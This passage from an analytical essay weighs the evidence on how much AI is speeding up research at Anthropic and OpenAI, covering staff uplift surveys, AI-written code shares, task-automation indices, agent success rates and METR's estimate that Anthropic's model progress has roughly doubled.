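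Reported gains at Anthropic have risen quickly. In an earlier survey, staff said they used Claude in 60% of their work and estimated a productivity gain of 50%, an uplift of 1.5. In the March 2026 poll, the median reported uplift was 4 for working with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The poll asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on regardless, which should have excluded Cadillac tasks, but METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys tend to think of the tasks they do now. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition, and because METR had shown that developers can overestimate such gains.

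Outsiders used different methods and got lower numbers. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that serial uplift at Anthropic was about 1.55, or about 1.75 for research engineering alone. He thought that employees who had considered the question in detail would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) later inferred an uplift of about 2.5 from the growth in Anthropic's code output. Estimates for one company in one spring therefore ranged from about 1.5 to 4.

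The later figure of 12 times is even harder to interpret because it comes from an informal report with no fixed question or known sample. The rise from 4 to 12 could partly reflect different people answering or a different idea of what counts as uplift. I would treat the rise as evidence that staff feel much faster than they did in March, rather than as a measurement showing that uplift has tripled.

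### A survey designed to rule something out

The way a company surveys its staff can also bias their answers downward. In May 2026, METR published a critical review of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The most important survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

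METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that 16 people is a small sample, and that the lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. The survey opened with a statement to staff that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the danger in or out, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR also doubts that the respondents were well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities would match how often such predictions come true.

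Five employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted only those five, then reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR criticised Anthropic for counting one of the five as a no when that person had never directly answered the question. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. For future surveys, it recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and either a "<1%" option or letting respondents enter any percentage.

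This survey was about replacing researchers, not uplift, so the criticism doesn't apply directly to the poll of 130. But the same weaknesses could affect any staff survey used to make a decision. Anthropic wanted to show that a danger was absent, and METR found that the framing could have led staff to understate what the model could do. If a survey could trigger export controls, staff might instead overstate the model's abilities, particularly at a company that wants those controls.

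### Comparing task times

Analysts can estimate how long finished work would have taken without AI instead of relying on self-reports. Epoch AI had language models estimate this for software engineers' code and compared the estimates with the time the engineers had available. Because individual estimates are noisy, Epoch AI used the median and sorted the results into broad groups.

Epoch AI treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something else. The result corresponds to the uplift on new tasks in METR's example, where that uplift was 3 and the gain in value was 2.24.

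A calculation for the whole economy has a similar problem. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated from Claude conversations that the chatbot cuts the time a task takes by 80%, and that people regularly use it for about 11% of work, weighted by wages. From these figures they derived a productivity gain of about 17%. METR points out that people bring Claude the tasks it speeds up most. Someone may translate a paragraph five times faster with Claude without doing all of a translator's work five times faster. If people shift far enough towards tasks that suit Claude, there could be a very large speed-up on the observed tasks but almost no gain in value.

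### From uplift to overall progress

Even a perfect measurement of uplift would not directly give the pace of progress, because faster researchers soon run into other bottlenecks. Besides the bottleneck in code review, Anthropic reports a surge of new ideas and tools, far more than its staff can pursue.

Greenblatt's formula from the last section turns a fourfold serial uplift into research progress about 2.15 times as fast. He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better methods and one third to larger training runs, which use more computing power. Faster researchers speed up only the first part, so overall progress becomes ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75 times as fast. The other labour exponents he finds somewhat plausible, 0.3 and 0.7, give about 1.3 and 2.1.

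Estimates differ more widely on how much uplift it would take to double overall progress, which Anthropic's safety policy treats as a threshold. Greenblatt calculates a serial uplift of about 5.3. By his reading, a timelines model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8. Anthropic wrote in the spring that a doubling would need an uplift roughly ten times larger than what it observed, which would be about 40 if it meant the poll's figure. Greenblatt is very sceptical of that claim. Kwa gets about 3.5, but for research progress alone, without the contribution of larger training runs.

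If the figure of twelve were serial uplift, Greenblatt's formula would make overall progress nearly three times as fast, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the pace had roughly doubled. Both estimates could still be right, because the models tested in October came out of research from earlier months, when uplift was lower. Staff may also have meant something less valuable than serial uplift, or computing power may hold research back more than the formula assumes.

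### Could uplift trigger a denial policy?

Uplift is useful to a government mainly because it should rise early. Researchers have to become more productive before their work can produce better models, and months can pass between an experiment and the model that benefits from it. A government that waits for faster improvement in released models will see the effect only after that delay. If uplift kept rising from one model generation to the next, that would also suggest the speed-up was not a one-time gain.

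But the error in self-reports can easily be as large as the warning time. METR's respondents put their gain in value at a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. If uplift keeps growing at that rate and respondents overstate it by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in the 2025 trial did, a trigger would go off about 11 months too soon. With faster growth, it would be early by fewer months. A trigger set at 3 would have gone off in March 2026 according to Anthropic's poll, but would still have been far from going off according to Greenblatt.

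Changes in reported speedup over time are more trustworthy than the levels if the same people answer the same question, because a constant exaggeration cancels out. For this reason, METR wants to repeat its survey with the same participants, and to compare their forecasts with what they later report. It also advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or people who study productivity, who may judge the gains more soberly than the researchers do. But the exaggeration may not stay constant, because people who have not worked without AI for a year may find it harder and harder to imagine how long their work would take without it.

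An outside evaluator could at least run the survey instead of the company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic combined employee surveys with about 15 interviews and internal data on models, staff and computing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

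## The share of code and research work done by AI

Estimates of uplift depend on people imagining how their work would have gone without AI. AI companies can also use their own records to count the lines of code a model wrote and the tasks an agent completed. These counts don't depend on anyone's memory or imagination, but inferring the pace of research from them requires more assumptions.

### Counting AI-written code

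Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026 the share had passed 80%. Anthropic said in an October securities filing that the share exceeded 90% in September, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The amount of code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and has grown every quarter since.

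| Period | Daily code per engineer (2024 = 1) | Share written by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | low single digits |
| First quarter 2025 | 1.2 | |
| Second quarter 2025 | 1.5 | |
| Third quarter 2025 | 1.9 | |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 2.5 | |
| First quarter 2026 | 5.8 | |
| Second quarter 2026 | 8 | over 80% (May) |
| Third quarter 2026 | over 45 | over 90% (September) |

Anthropic calculated the May figure as Claude's share of the lines that staff had merged into the production codebase, which excludes scripts and experimental code. The company's leaders had already estimated a share of 90% or more with that code included, so part of the rise between May and September could come from a broader definition, if Anthropic used one in the filing.

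The May figure is also probably too low. Anthropic's attribution software misses some of the lines Claude writes, and the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include those in files that other programs generate automatically.

Anthropic calculates code per person by dividing by everyone who has contributed any code in the past twelve months. The average would probably fall if salespeople started writing small programs with Claude, and it would rise if occasional contributors stopped coding. Neither effect is likely to explain much of an eightfold rise. The jump from 8 to 45 in a single quarter is stranger, because output had never before grown by more than a factor of 2.3 in a quarter. A change in counting could explain some of it.

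OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says AI writes 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code*. One team there spent five months building an internal product without writing any code by hand, and its agents produced about a million lines in 1,500 pull requests, according to a summary on daily.dev. To compare countries, a government would need the share for Chinese developers, counted in the same way.

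### Why the share says little near 100%

Suppose a company's engineers write 100 lines of code a day by hand and AI writes 900, so AI's share is 90%. If AI's output grows tenfold, its share rises to 98.9%. The share also rises to 98.9% if AI's output stays the same and the engineers write only 10 lines by hand. A trigger set at 98% would go off in both cases, even though the company produces slightly less code than before in the second.

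Anthropic's numbers show a similar pattern. Claude's share rose by about ten percentage points between May and September, while code per engineer grew more than fivefold between the second and third quarters. That share can't rise much further. For the OpenAI team that writes nothing by hand, the share is already 100%, and it would stay there if the team became twice as productive or stopped making progress.

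The last few percent of code, which is not credited to Claude, may not be human work either. If people wrote 10% of the code at Anthropic, and each engineer produced 45 times as much code as in 2024, people would be writing 4.5 times as much by hand as they did before Claude Code existed. This is hard to believe, given that one employee reported in the spring that they had not written any code for about five months. If engineers still typed as much code as in 2024, it would make up only about 2% of the total. Most of the other uncredited code is probably generated files and code by Claude that the attribution software missed.

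Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI writes 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to generate lots of code with very little value. By that estimate, a 90% share does not amount to a tenfold gain, even though people write only a tenth of the code. The amount of code is more informative than the share because it can keep rising, but someone still has to estimate the value of the extra code.

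### What eight times the code implies

Kwa tried to do this with the figure for the second quarter of 2026. He treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else in the job, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas, and Greenblatt's formula for labour and experiment compute also uses it. The exponent on code is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa uses half, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. He also assumes that AI does nothing for the other half of the job. With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The factor would be about 1.9 if coding took only 30% of researchers' time, and about 3.5 if it took 60%.

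Cobb-Douglas also fixes how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. This is again an elasticity of substitution, σ, but between two parts of a researcher's job instead of between labour and compute. Cobb-Douglas sets it to 1, and nobody knows the real value for AI research. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with a more general formula that allows other values, and found that the answer hardly changes. His equations give these results:

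| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Uplift if code rises 8-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

When σ is low, extra code is worth little without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding. If they still produce eight times as much code, they must be coding about 23 times as fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. When σ is high, extra code is worth more, so researchers spend most of their time coding and need less than a fivefold speed-up to produce the same amount. In both cases, the value of the code and the speed of writing it have opposite effects on the answer, and these effects nearly cancel.

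The cancellation works only because Kwa starts from the total amount of code. If Anthropic had instead reported that coding was eight times as fast, the same range of σ would give results from 2.2 to 4.5.

Kwa also rules out the most pessimistic case, in which code is useless without a matching amount of other work. Researchers could then at most double both by spending all their time on the other work, so they would never choose to write eight times as much code.

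### Applying the calculation to the newer figure

The value of σ matters so little partly because Anthropic's code output happened to grow by a factor of 8. With half of the time spent on coding, the effects cancel best at a factor of about 7.4. At a factor of 45 they no longer cancel, and Kwa's equations give an uplift of 3.7 if σ is 0.5, 6.7 if σ is 1 and 12 if σ is 2.

This range is too wide to be much use to a government. It runs from slightly less than the median Anthropic's staff reported in March to the informal figure of twelve they reported later. Anthropic could narrow it by publishing how researchers now spend their time. They should be spending about 4% of it on coding if σ is 0.5 and about 96% if σ is 2, and either would be easy to notice.

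### Longer code, cheaper code and misspent time

All of this assumes that a line of code today is worth as much as a line in 2024, but AI tends to write longer code for the same job. In METR's early 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their code was about 1.8 times as long when they could use it (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by 1.8 gives about 4.4 times as much code, adjusted for length, and an uplift of 2.1. The confidence interval gives an uplift between 1.8 and 2.6.

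Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth. By late 2025 AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code, yet output per person was only 2.5 times the old level. Two quarters later it was 8 times that level, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones they replaced. But researchers who produce code that fast may stop reading it, and so leave in lines they would otherwise have cut. Anthropic could test this by having a model delete as many lines as possible from samples of old and new code without changing what the programs do. If far more of the new code could be deleted, the eightfold figure should be reduced a lot.

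AI also makes it easy to write code that barely matters. Nate Rush, a METR colleague who commented on Kwa's draft, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. This would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code, and an uplift of only 1.6. *My picture of the present in AI* also gives an uplift of 1.6 for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, an estimate made before Mythos Preview was announced.

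Kwa's formula already allows for some of this, because each extra line adds less than the one before. He also considers a version in which AI helps less with high-stakes code, so that if people write simple scripts 27 times as fast, they write code for an important training run only 3 times as fast. With that change and the discount for wordiness, the uplift is around 2.

The hardest assumption to check is that people spend their time where it helps research most. Kwa infers the value of the extra code from researchers' choice to write it. They may have had other reasons, such as enjoying work with agents or wanting output to show. Anthropic says it doesn't reward anyone for lines of code, but some of the new code goes into products it sells, and better products don't speed up research directly.

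Kwa still thinks uplift was probably above 2 in the second quarter, because an estimate below 2 requires a large discount for at least one of these problems, and AI must also have helped somewhat with work other than coding. That seems like a reasonable best guess, but the discounts multiply, and Rush got 1.6 by applying only two moderate ones.

### Code compared with finished products

Studies of ordinary software companies give some idea of how much of the extra code is useful. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. So the additional code was not obviously worse, but that doesn't show that anyone needed it.

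The order matters for anyone designing a trigger because managers set a target for an easily counted quantity and staff met it. An AI company could probably also keep its code output below a threshold, or push it above one, if it wanted to.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match, which at face value suggests that demand for the software did not grow correspondingly.

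If research at Anthropic followed the same pattern, eight times the code would mean only about 1.7 times as much finished work. The comparison is very rough, because a release needs testing, design and marketing, while an experiment needs chips and someone to interpret the result. But in both cases new code is worth little until the other steps are done, and Anthropic's staff already struggle to review all the code.

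The amount of code written well outside the AI companies is also growing quickly. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 rate. Claude Code alone made 4.5% of public commits, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A large rise in code at an AI developer therefore shows that it uses coding agents heavily, as many other companies now do.

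### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Measures of research tasks come closer to what a government wants to know, because they can include planning experiments and interpreting results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned a level of automation.

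The levels come from an Epoch AI scale that resembles the one for self-driving cars. At the lowest level, AI isn't involved. At the next levels it assists, then collaborates, then leads, meaning it does most of the task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. At the highest level it works with no human involvement. In August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90%, and did none of the measured work entirely alone.

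The rise from 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate the change in what Claude can do. A task counts as led by AI only once Claude goes from collaborating on it to leading it. If many kinds of task are about equally hard, a modest improvement can move many of them past that threshold at around the same time. More than 60% of the work was at the collaborating level in August, so another large jump could follow without any sudden change in the models.

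The result also depends on how Anthropic divides the work. If a company splits debugging into twenty categories and research planning into two, better debugging moves the total ten times as much as better planning, unless the company weights the categories by importance. Weighting by staff time gives a task less weight as AI takes it over, because people spend less time on it, so the total increasingly reflects the work that people still do.

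The choice of month also matters, because by July staff had probably moved towards tasks that suited Claude. In an earlier staff survey, Anthropic found that 27% of the work people did with Claude would not have happened without it. An index built from such tasks can show a high share of AI work even if people still do most of their previous work themselves.

Claude was also grading work done by Claude, and a model could share blind spots with the copy whose work it grades. Outside evaluators could check for this with little effort by having people grade a random sample of the same tasks. They would need access to internal messages and documents, which raises questions about disclosure.

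The top level of the index may interest governments most, because full recursive self-improvement would require AI to do all the work at that level. In August, AI's share there was zero. A trigger set near 100% would be easy to justify but would come very late, since a company whose staff only supervise could already be improving its models much faster than before.

### Which tasks OpenAI's agents finish

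OpenAI measures how often agents succeed at the work researchers give them. An AI classifier processes the sessions, estimates how long a person would have needed for each task and classifies each attempt as a success or failure. From March to October 2026, agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

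These averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for running and serving models. A company could raise its overall success rate just by having agents watch more training runs.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise in the success rate does not measure model improvement alone. Researchers may learn to stop giving agents hopeless tasks, which would raise the rate, or come to trust them with harder work, which would lower it. The rate also covers only work that someone chose to delegate. If researchers delegated a tenth of their tasks, a success rate of 46% would mean that agents finished less than 5% of the total.

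The classifier also has to estimate how long each task would take a person. METR tested such estimates by language models and found them within a factor of two to three of human estimates, although Epoch AI warns that this result does not carry over directly to its own data. An error of that size can easily move a three-hour task into the next range, where it would count as six hours. Epoch AI also repeated its estimates for 20 pull requests with a model that reasoned for longer, and only one changed category, so the estimates are consistent but could still be systematically wrong.

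OpenAI's September analysis excluded tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If a third of all tasks were unclear and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, the true success rate across all tasks could be anywhere from 31% to 64%. OpenAI revised its method for the November figures.

Even an accurate success rate for single tasks can give a misleading picture of whole projects. Suppose a small project consists of five tasks, all of which have to work, and failures are independent:

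| Success rate per task | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|
| 23% | 0.06% |
| 46% | 2% |
| 79% | 31% |
| 90% | 59% |

Doubling the success rate on single tasks from 23% to 46% makes a fully automated project about 32 times as likely, but still very rare. Agents could then go from finishing few projects to finishing most of them as the single-task rate rose from about 80% to 90%. Real agents can retry after a failure, which would make the change come sooner. Either way, a government tracking the share of completed projects would get very little warning, and one tracking single tasks would find it hard to tell which increase mattered.

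Researchers save time well before this point, because they can step in when an agent gets stuck. In a possible sign of this, OpenAI reports fewer posts in an internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments also saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them to work on other system improvements. These measures are crude, but they suggest that researchers need less help from their colleagues.

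### Counting use instead of success

Companies can also measure how much AI their researchers use. Unlike a share, this measure is not capped at 100%. The company paper *How agents are transforming work* reported that median use in OpenAI's research group, measured by the text that models produced, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Researchers at the 90th percentile were using $23,000 a day.

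However, AI use is an input to research, and it can grow without much change in the research itself. OpenAI warned, according to EconoTimes, that the October increase could partly reflect more expensive models and changes in how agents work. An agent that tries ten approaches and keeps one uses about ten times as much AI as one that succeeds on the first try.

In the November report, OpenAI's median researcher answered a hypothetical question by saying they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents. That answer implies that a team with agents does about as well as a team 1.7 times its size without them, which is a real gain but far less than 56-fold.

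### Can models choose the research?

High success rates on delegated tasks don't show who decides what to delegate. The most direct evidence so far comes from an Anthropic test in which models suggested next steps for research work. A copy of Claude judged their suggestions against researchers' choices at 129 moments, from sessions between January and March 2026, when the researcher had gone on a detour. The models saw only the work from before each detour.

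The judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. Because the sample of moments was so small, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight or nine points. The improvement is probably real, since both models were tested on the same moments, but its size is uncertain.

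Anthropic deliberately chose moments when researchers had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. In a comparison set of moments when the researcher had chosen well, models won only about 20% of the time. If researchers go wrong at one decision in ten and the rest are like the comparison set, the model would beat them at about 24% of all decisions. It would win more than half only if researchers went wrong at more than about 68% of them.

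The comparison set helps address the worry that the judge favours any answer from AI, since such a judge would have favoured AI answers there too. It does not rule out subtler bias, such as a preference for suggestions that resemble what the judge would have done. Running the suggested steps and comparing the results would resolve more of the doubt, but it would take more computing.

These decisions are also small, such as what to try next when a training run keeps crashing. Choosing which problems a team will work on for the next quarter is harder to test, because the results may take months to appear and nobody learns what the alternative would have achieved.

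Anthropic argues that this gap may matter less than it seems. Big new ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is already good at. The company concludes that its evidence implies a compounding acceleration even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, because people could concentrate on setting direction, which is a small fraction of the work.

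The first part of the argument is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If setting direction took 5% of researchers' time before AI, completely automating everything else would make them at most 20 times as fast. That would be a larger speed-up than any Anthropic's staff have reported, and it could take several model generations to arrive. But once AI had taken over the other 95%, any further gains would have to come from better judgement or more computing power.

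## How fast models are improving overall

Better code and better research decisions matter to a government only if they lead to better models. A developer can check for this by measuring how much each new method improves training, or by testing finished models and seeing how quickly their scores rise. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the scores.

### Compute multipliers

A model can improve because its developer used more computing power or found better methods. To compare the two, developers express better methods as a compute multiplier, which is how many times more computing power training would need to get the same result without them.

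Researchers can measure a new training method's multiplier by first training a series of small models with the old method, giving each more computing power than the last, and recording how many errors they make. Then they repeat the series with the new method. If the old method needs 10 units of computing power to reach a certain error rate and the new one needs 8, the multiplier is 1.25. The multipliers of separate improvements can be multiplied as long as the improvements don't overlap, so five of this size make training about three times as efficient. Cotra multiplies these multipliers by the computing power used in training, calls the result "effective compute", and treats it as a measure of overall capability.

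The developer then has to predict whether the gain will hold in a much larger model. Anthropic's Science of Scaling team tries to reduce this uncertainty before the company commits its computing power, according to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an interview with the team's head. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scale. Such a change might multiply efficiency by 1.2 in a small test and by 3 in a frontier training run. Most software progress may also come from better training data rather than new algorithms, and small tests of algorithms would miss that progress.

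Anthropic's speed test looks similar but measures how much Claude can speed up small-model training code. That speed-up rose from about 3 times to 52 times in a year. Frontier training did not become 52 times cheaper, because its code has much less waste to remove. For example, if the test's starting code uses 1.5% of a chip's capacity, code that runs 52 times faster would use 78%. If a frontier training run already uses 40%, even perfect code could make it only 2.5 times faster.

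If software efficiency normally triples each year, a real 52-fold saving would equal about three and a half years of progress. The test is better evidence of how good Claude has become at one kind of engineering, which should speed up researchers, than of how much more efficient training has become.

Developers' records of compute multipliers would be a more direct measure of how fast models are improving. Anthropic showed METR its estimates of algorithmic progress in the autumn but did not let METR publish them, so the public evidence is mainly benchmark scores.

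### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment lasted eleven weeks, ended on 29 October 2026 and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

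METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 on well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear goal and a gradable result. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team was not unanimous. METR also relied on records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

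The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

Other analyses of the scores give quite different results. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic had published an estimate of about 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models.

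| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Without the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about difficulty, so the real uncertainty is larger. METR found that most of the alternatives giving 1.1 to 2.9 fit the data about equally well, so the scores alone can't rule out that the pace has barely changed. METR's conclusion also rests on other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted.

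### Estimating a change of slope

To test for acceleration, an analyst plots each model's score against its date, fits one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divides the second slope by the first. With only a few models on each side, one unusual model can change that ratio a lot.

Anthropic fitted a line to eight of its models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, and found that they gained about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of it. But Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above the line. These two results fit a one-time jump at least as well as they fit a faster trend.

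Anthropic's unreleased models helped METR choose between these explanations. METR could place them on the same timeline as the public models by using the date when most employees got access. Mowshowitz thinks that the public models alone could still have supported a single jump at Mythos Preview, but that the unreleased models rule this out. METR said more cautiously that the unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible.

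Analysts can also test whether an accelerating curve predicts the capabilities of new models better than a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the earlier models, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added another model and repeated this. Three of the four measures showed acceleration. The best fit for those three was a pair of lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which produce intermediate reasoning before they answer. The reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the ordinary models. Several other curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate.

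This earlier acceleration complicates METR's comparison, because reasoning models arrived during METR's baseline period. If Anthropic's pace doubled in February 2025 and has not changed since, the baseline would contain eleven months at the old pace and eight at the new one, an average of about 1.4 times the old pace. Progress after October 2025 would then look about 1.4 times as fast as the baseline, even though the pace did not change in October. A one-time jump in capability within the baseline would instead make the earlier period look faster, and any later acceleration look smaller. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate as one reason the true acceleration could be lower.

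### What the choice of benchmarks does

Capability indices have no natural unit like metres or seconds. To put different tests on one scale, analysts estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. In Epoch AI's mathematics index, these are related by:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The number a describes how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. On this scale, going from 98% to 99% correct on similar questions counts as much as going from 50% to 67%. When models answer almost everything correctly, a few questions, or even a few mistakes in the answer key, can therefore greatly change the slope. METR warns that models are increasingly close to this point on Anthropic's benchmarks.

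The assumed spread of difficulty matters for a similar reason. If a developer's best score rises from 100 to 110 in one year and from 110 to 130 in the next, the pace of progress seems to have doubled. But if the hardest questions are only half as far apart in difficulty as assumed in the index, the second year's gain is worth 10 points and progress did not accelerate.

The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use them for training. The fourth, WeirdML, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its data best, so Epoch AI found no acceleration there. Progress may have been less general than the other measures suggest, but Epoch AI may also have missed a change because it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before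 reasoning models.

METR gives two possible reasons why the acceleration falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the later rise in its scores was only a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. A government can't tell from the published figures which explanation is right.

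Combining companies' results can also make progress appear to accelerate. Todd describes this effect for AI revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, combined growth speeds up even if neither company grows faster. The industry's best score could similarly start rising faster when a fast-improving company overtakes a slower-improving one.

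### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Even if Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI may not be the cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, by October 2026. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

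Anthropic staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they run far more experiments with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. If AI makes researchers three times as productive, they will have more ideas worth testing, and the company has a strong reason to give them three times as much computing power. Under Greenblatt's formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute, the extra labour multiplies research progress by 1.83 and the extra compute multiplies it by 1.64, for a combined factor of three.

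On this account, AI directly contributes 55% of the combined effect, measured on a logarithmic scale, and experiment compute contributes the other 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, and so attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, 36% to experiment compute and 20% to other things. The interviews offer some support for this, as one researcher told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

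The result depends on the exponents. AI's share would be 72% with a labour exponent of 0.9, but only 27% with an exponent of one third, which Ho and Whitfill derived from OpenAI's spending. Tadepalli doubts the higher exponent because research compute costs AI companies more than staff do.

The calculation also assumes that the unit cost of computing stays the same as a company uses more. In practice, Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them away from training and customers. If the cost of the next unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, Anthropic would add much less experiment compute, and AI's part of the combined effect would rise to 80%, which is still only 64% of the whole acceleration. Slow reallocation would have a similar effect only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe of a company for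 which computing is so important.

Tadepalli's account still needs evidence that experiment compute grew faster than it used to. Steady growth helps maintain the old pace of progress but doesn't accelerate it. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That total includes training and serving customers, so we can't tell from it whether experiments received a growing share. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by publishing its experiment compute for each quarter since early 2024. In September, it already proposed compute allocation as one of the measures for tracking AI development.

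The two estimates may also measure different things. In Tadepalli's account, Anthropic adds experiment compute because AI has made its researchers more productive. Without AI, much of that compute would have gone to something else, so AI arguably caused both parts of the increase. If METR's 80% includes everything that would disappear without AI, it is compatible with a direct contribution of 44%. A government would need to know which meaning a developer used before comparing the developer's figure with anyone else's.

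### Working backwards to researcher uplift

Cotra uses the doubled pace to calculate how much AI must be speeding up researchers. The calculation has three steps, and each depends on a different assumption.

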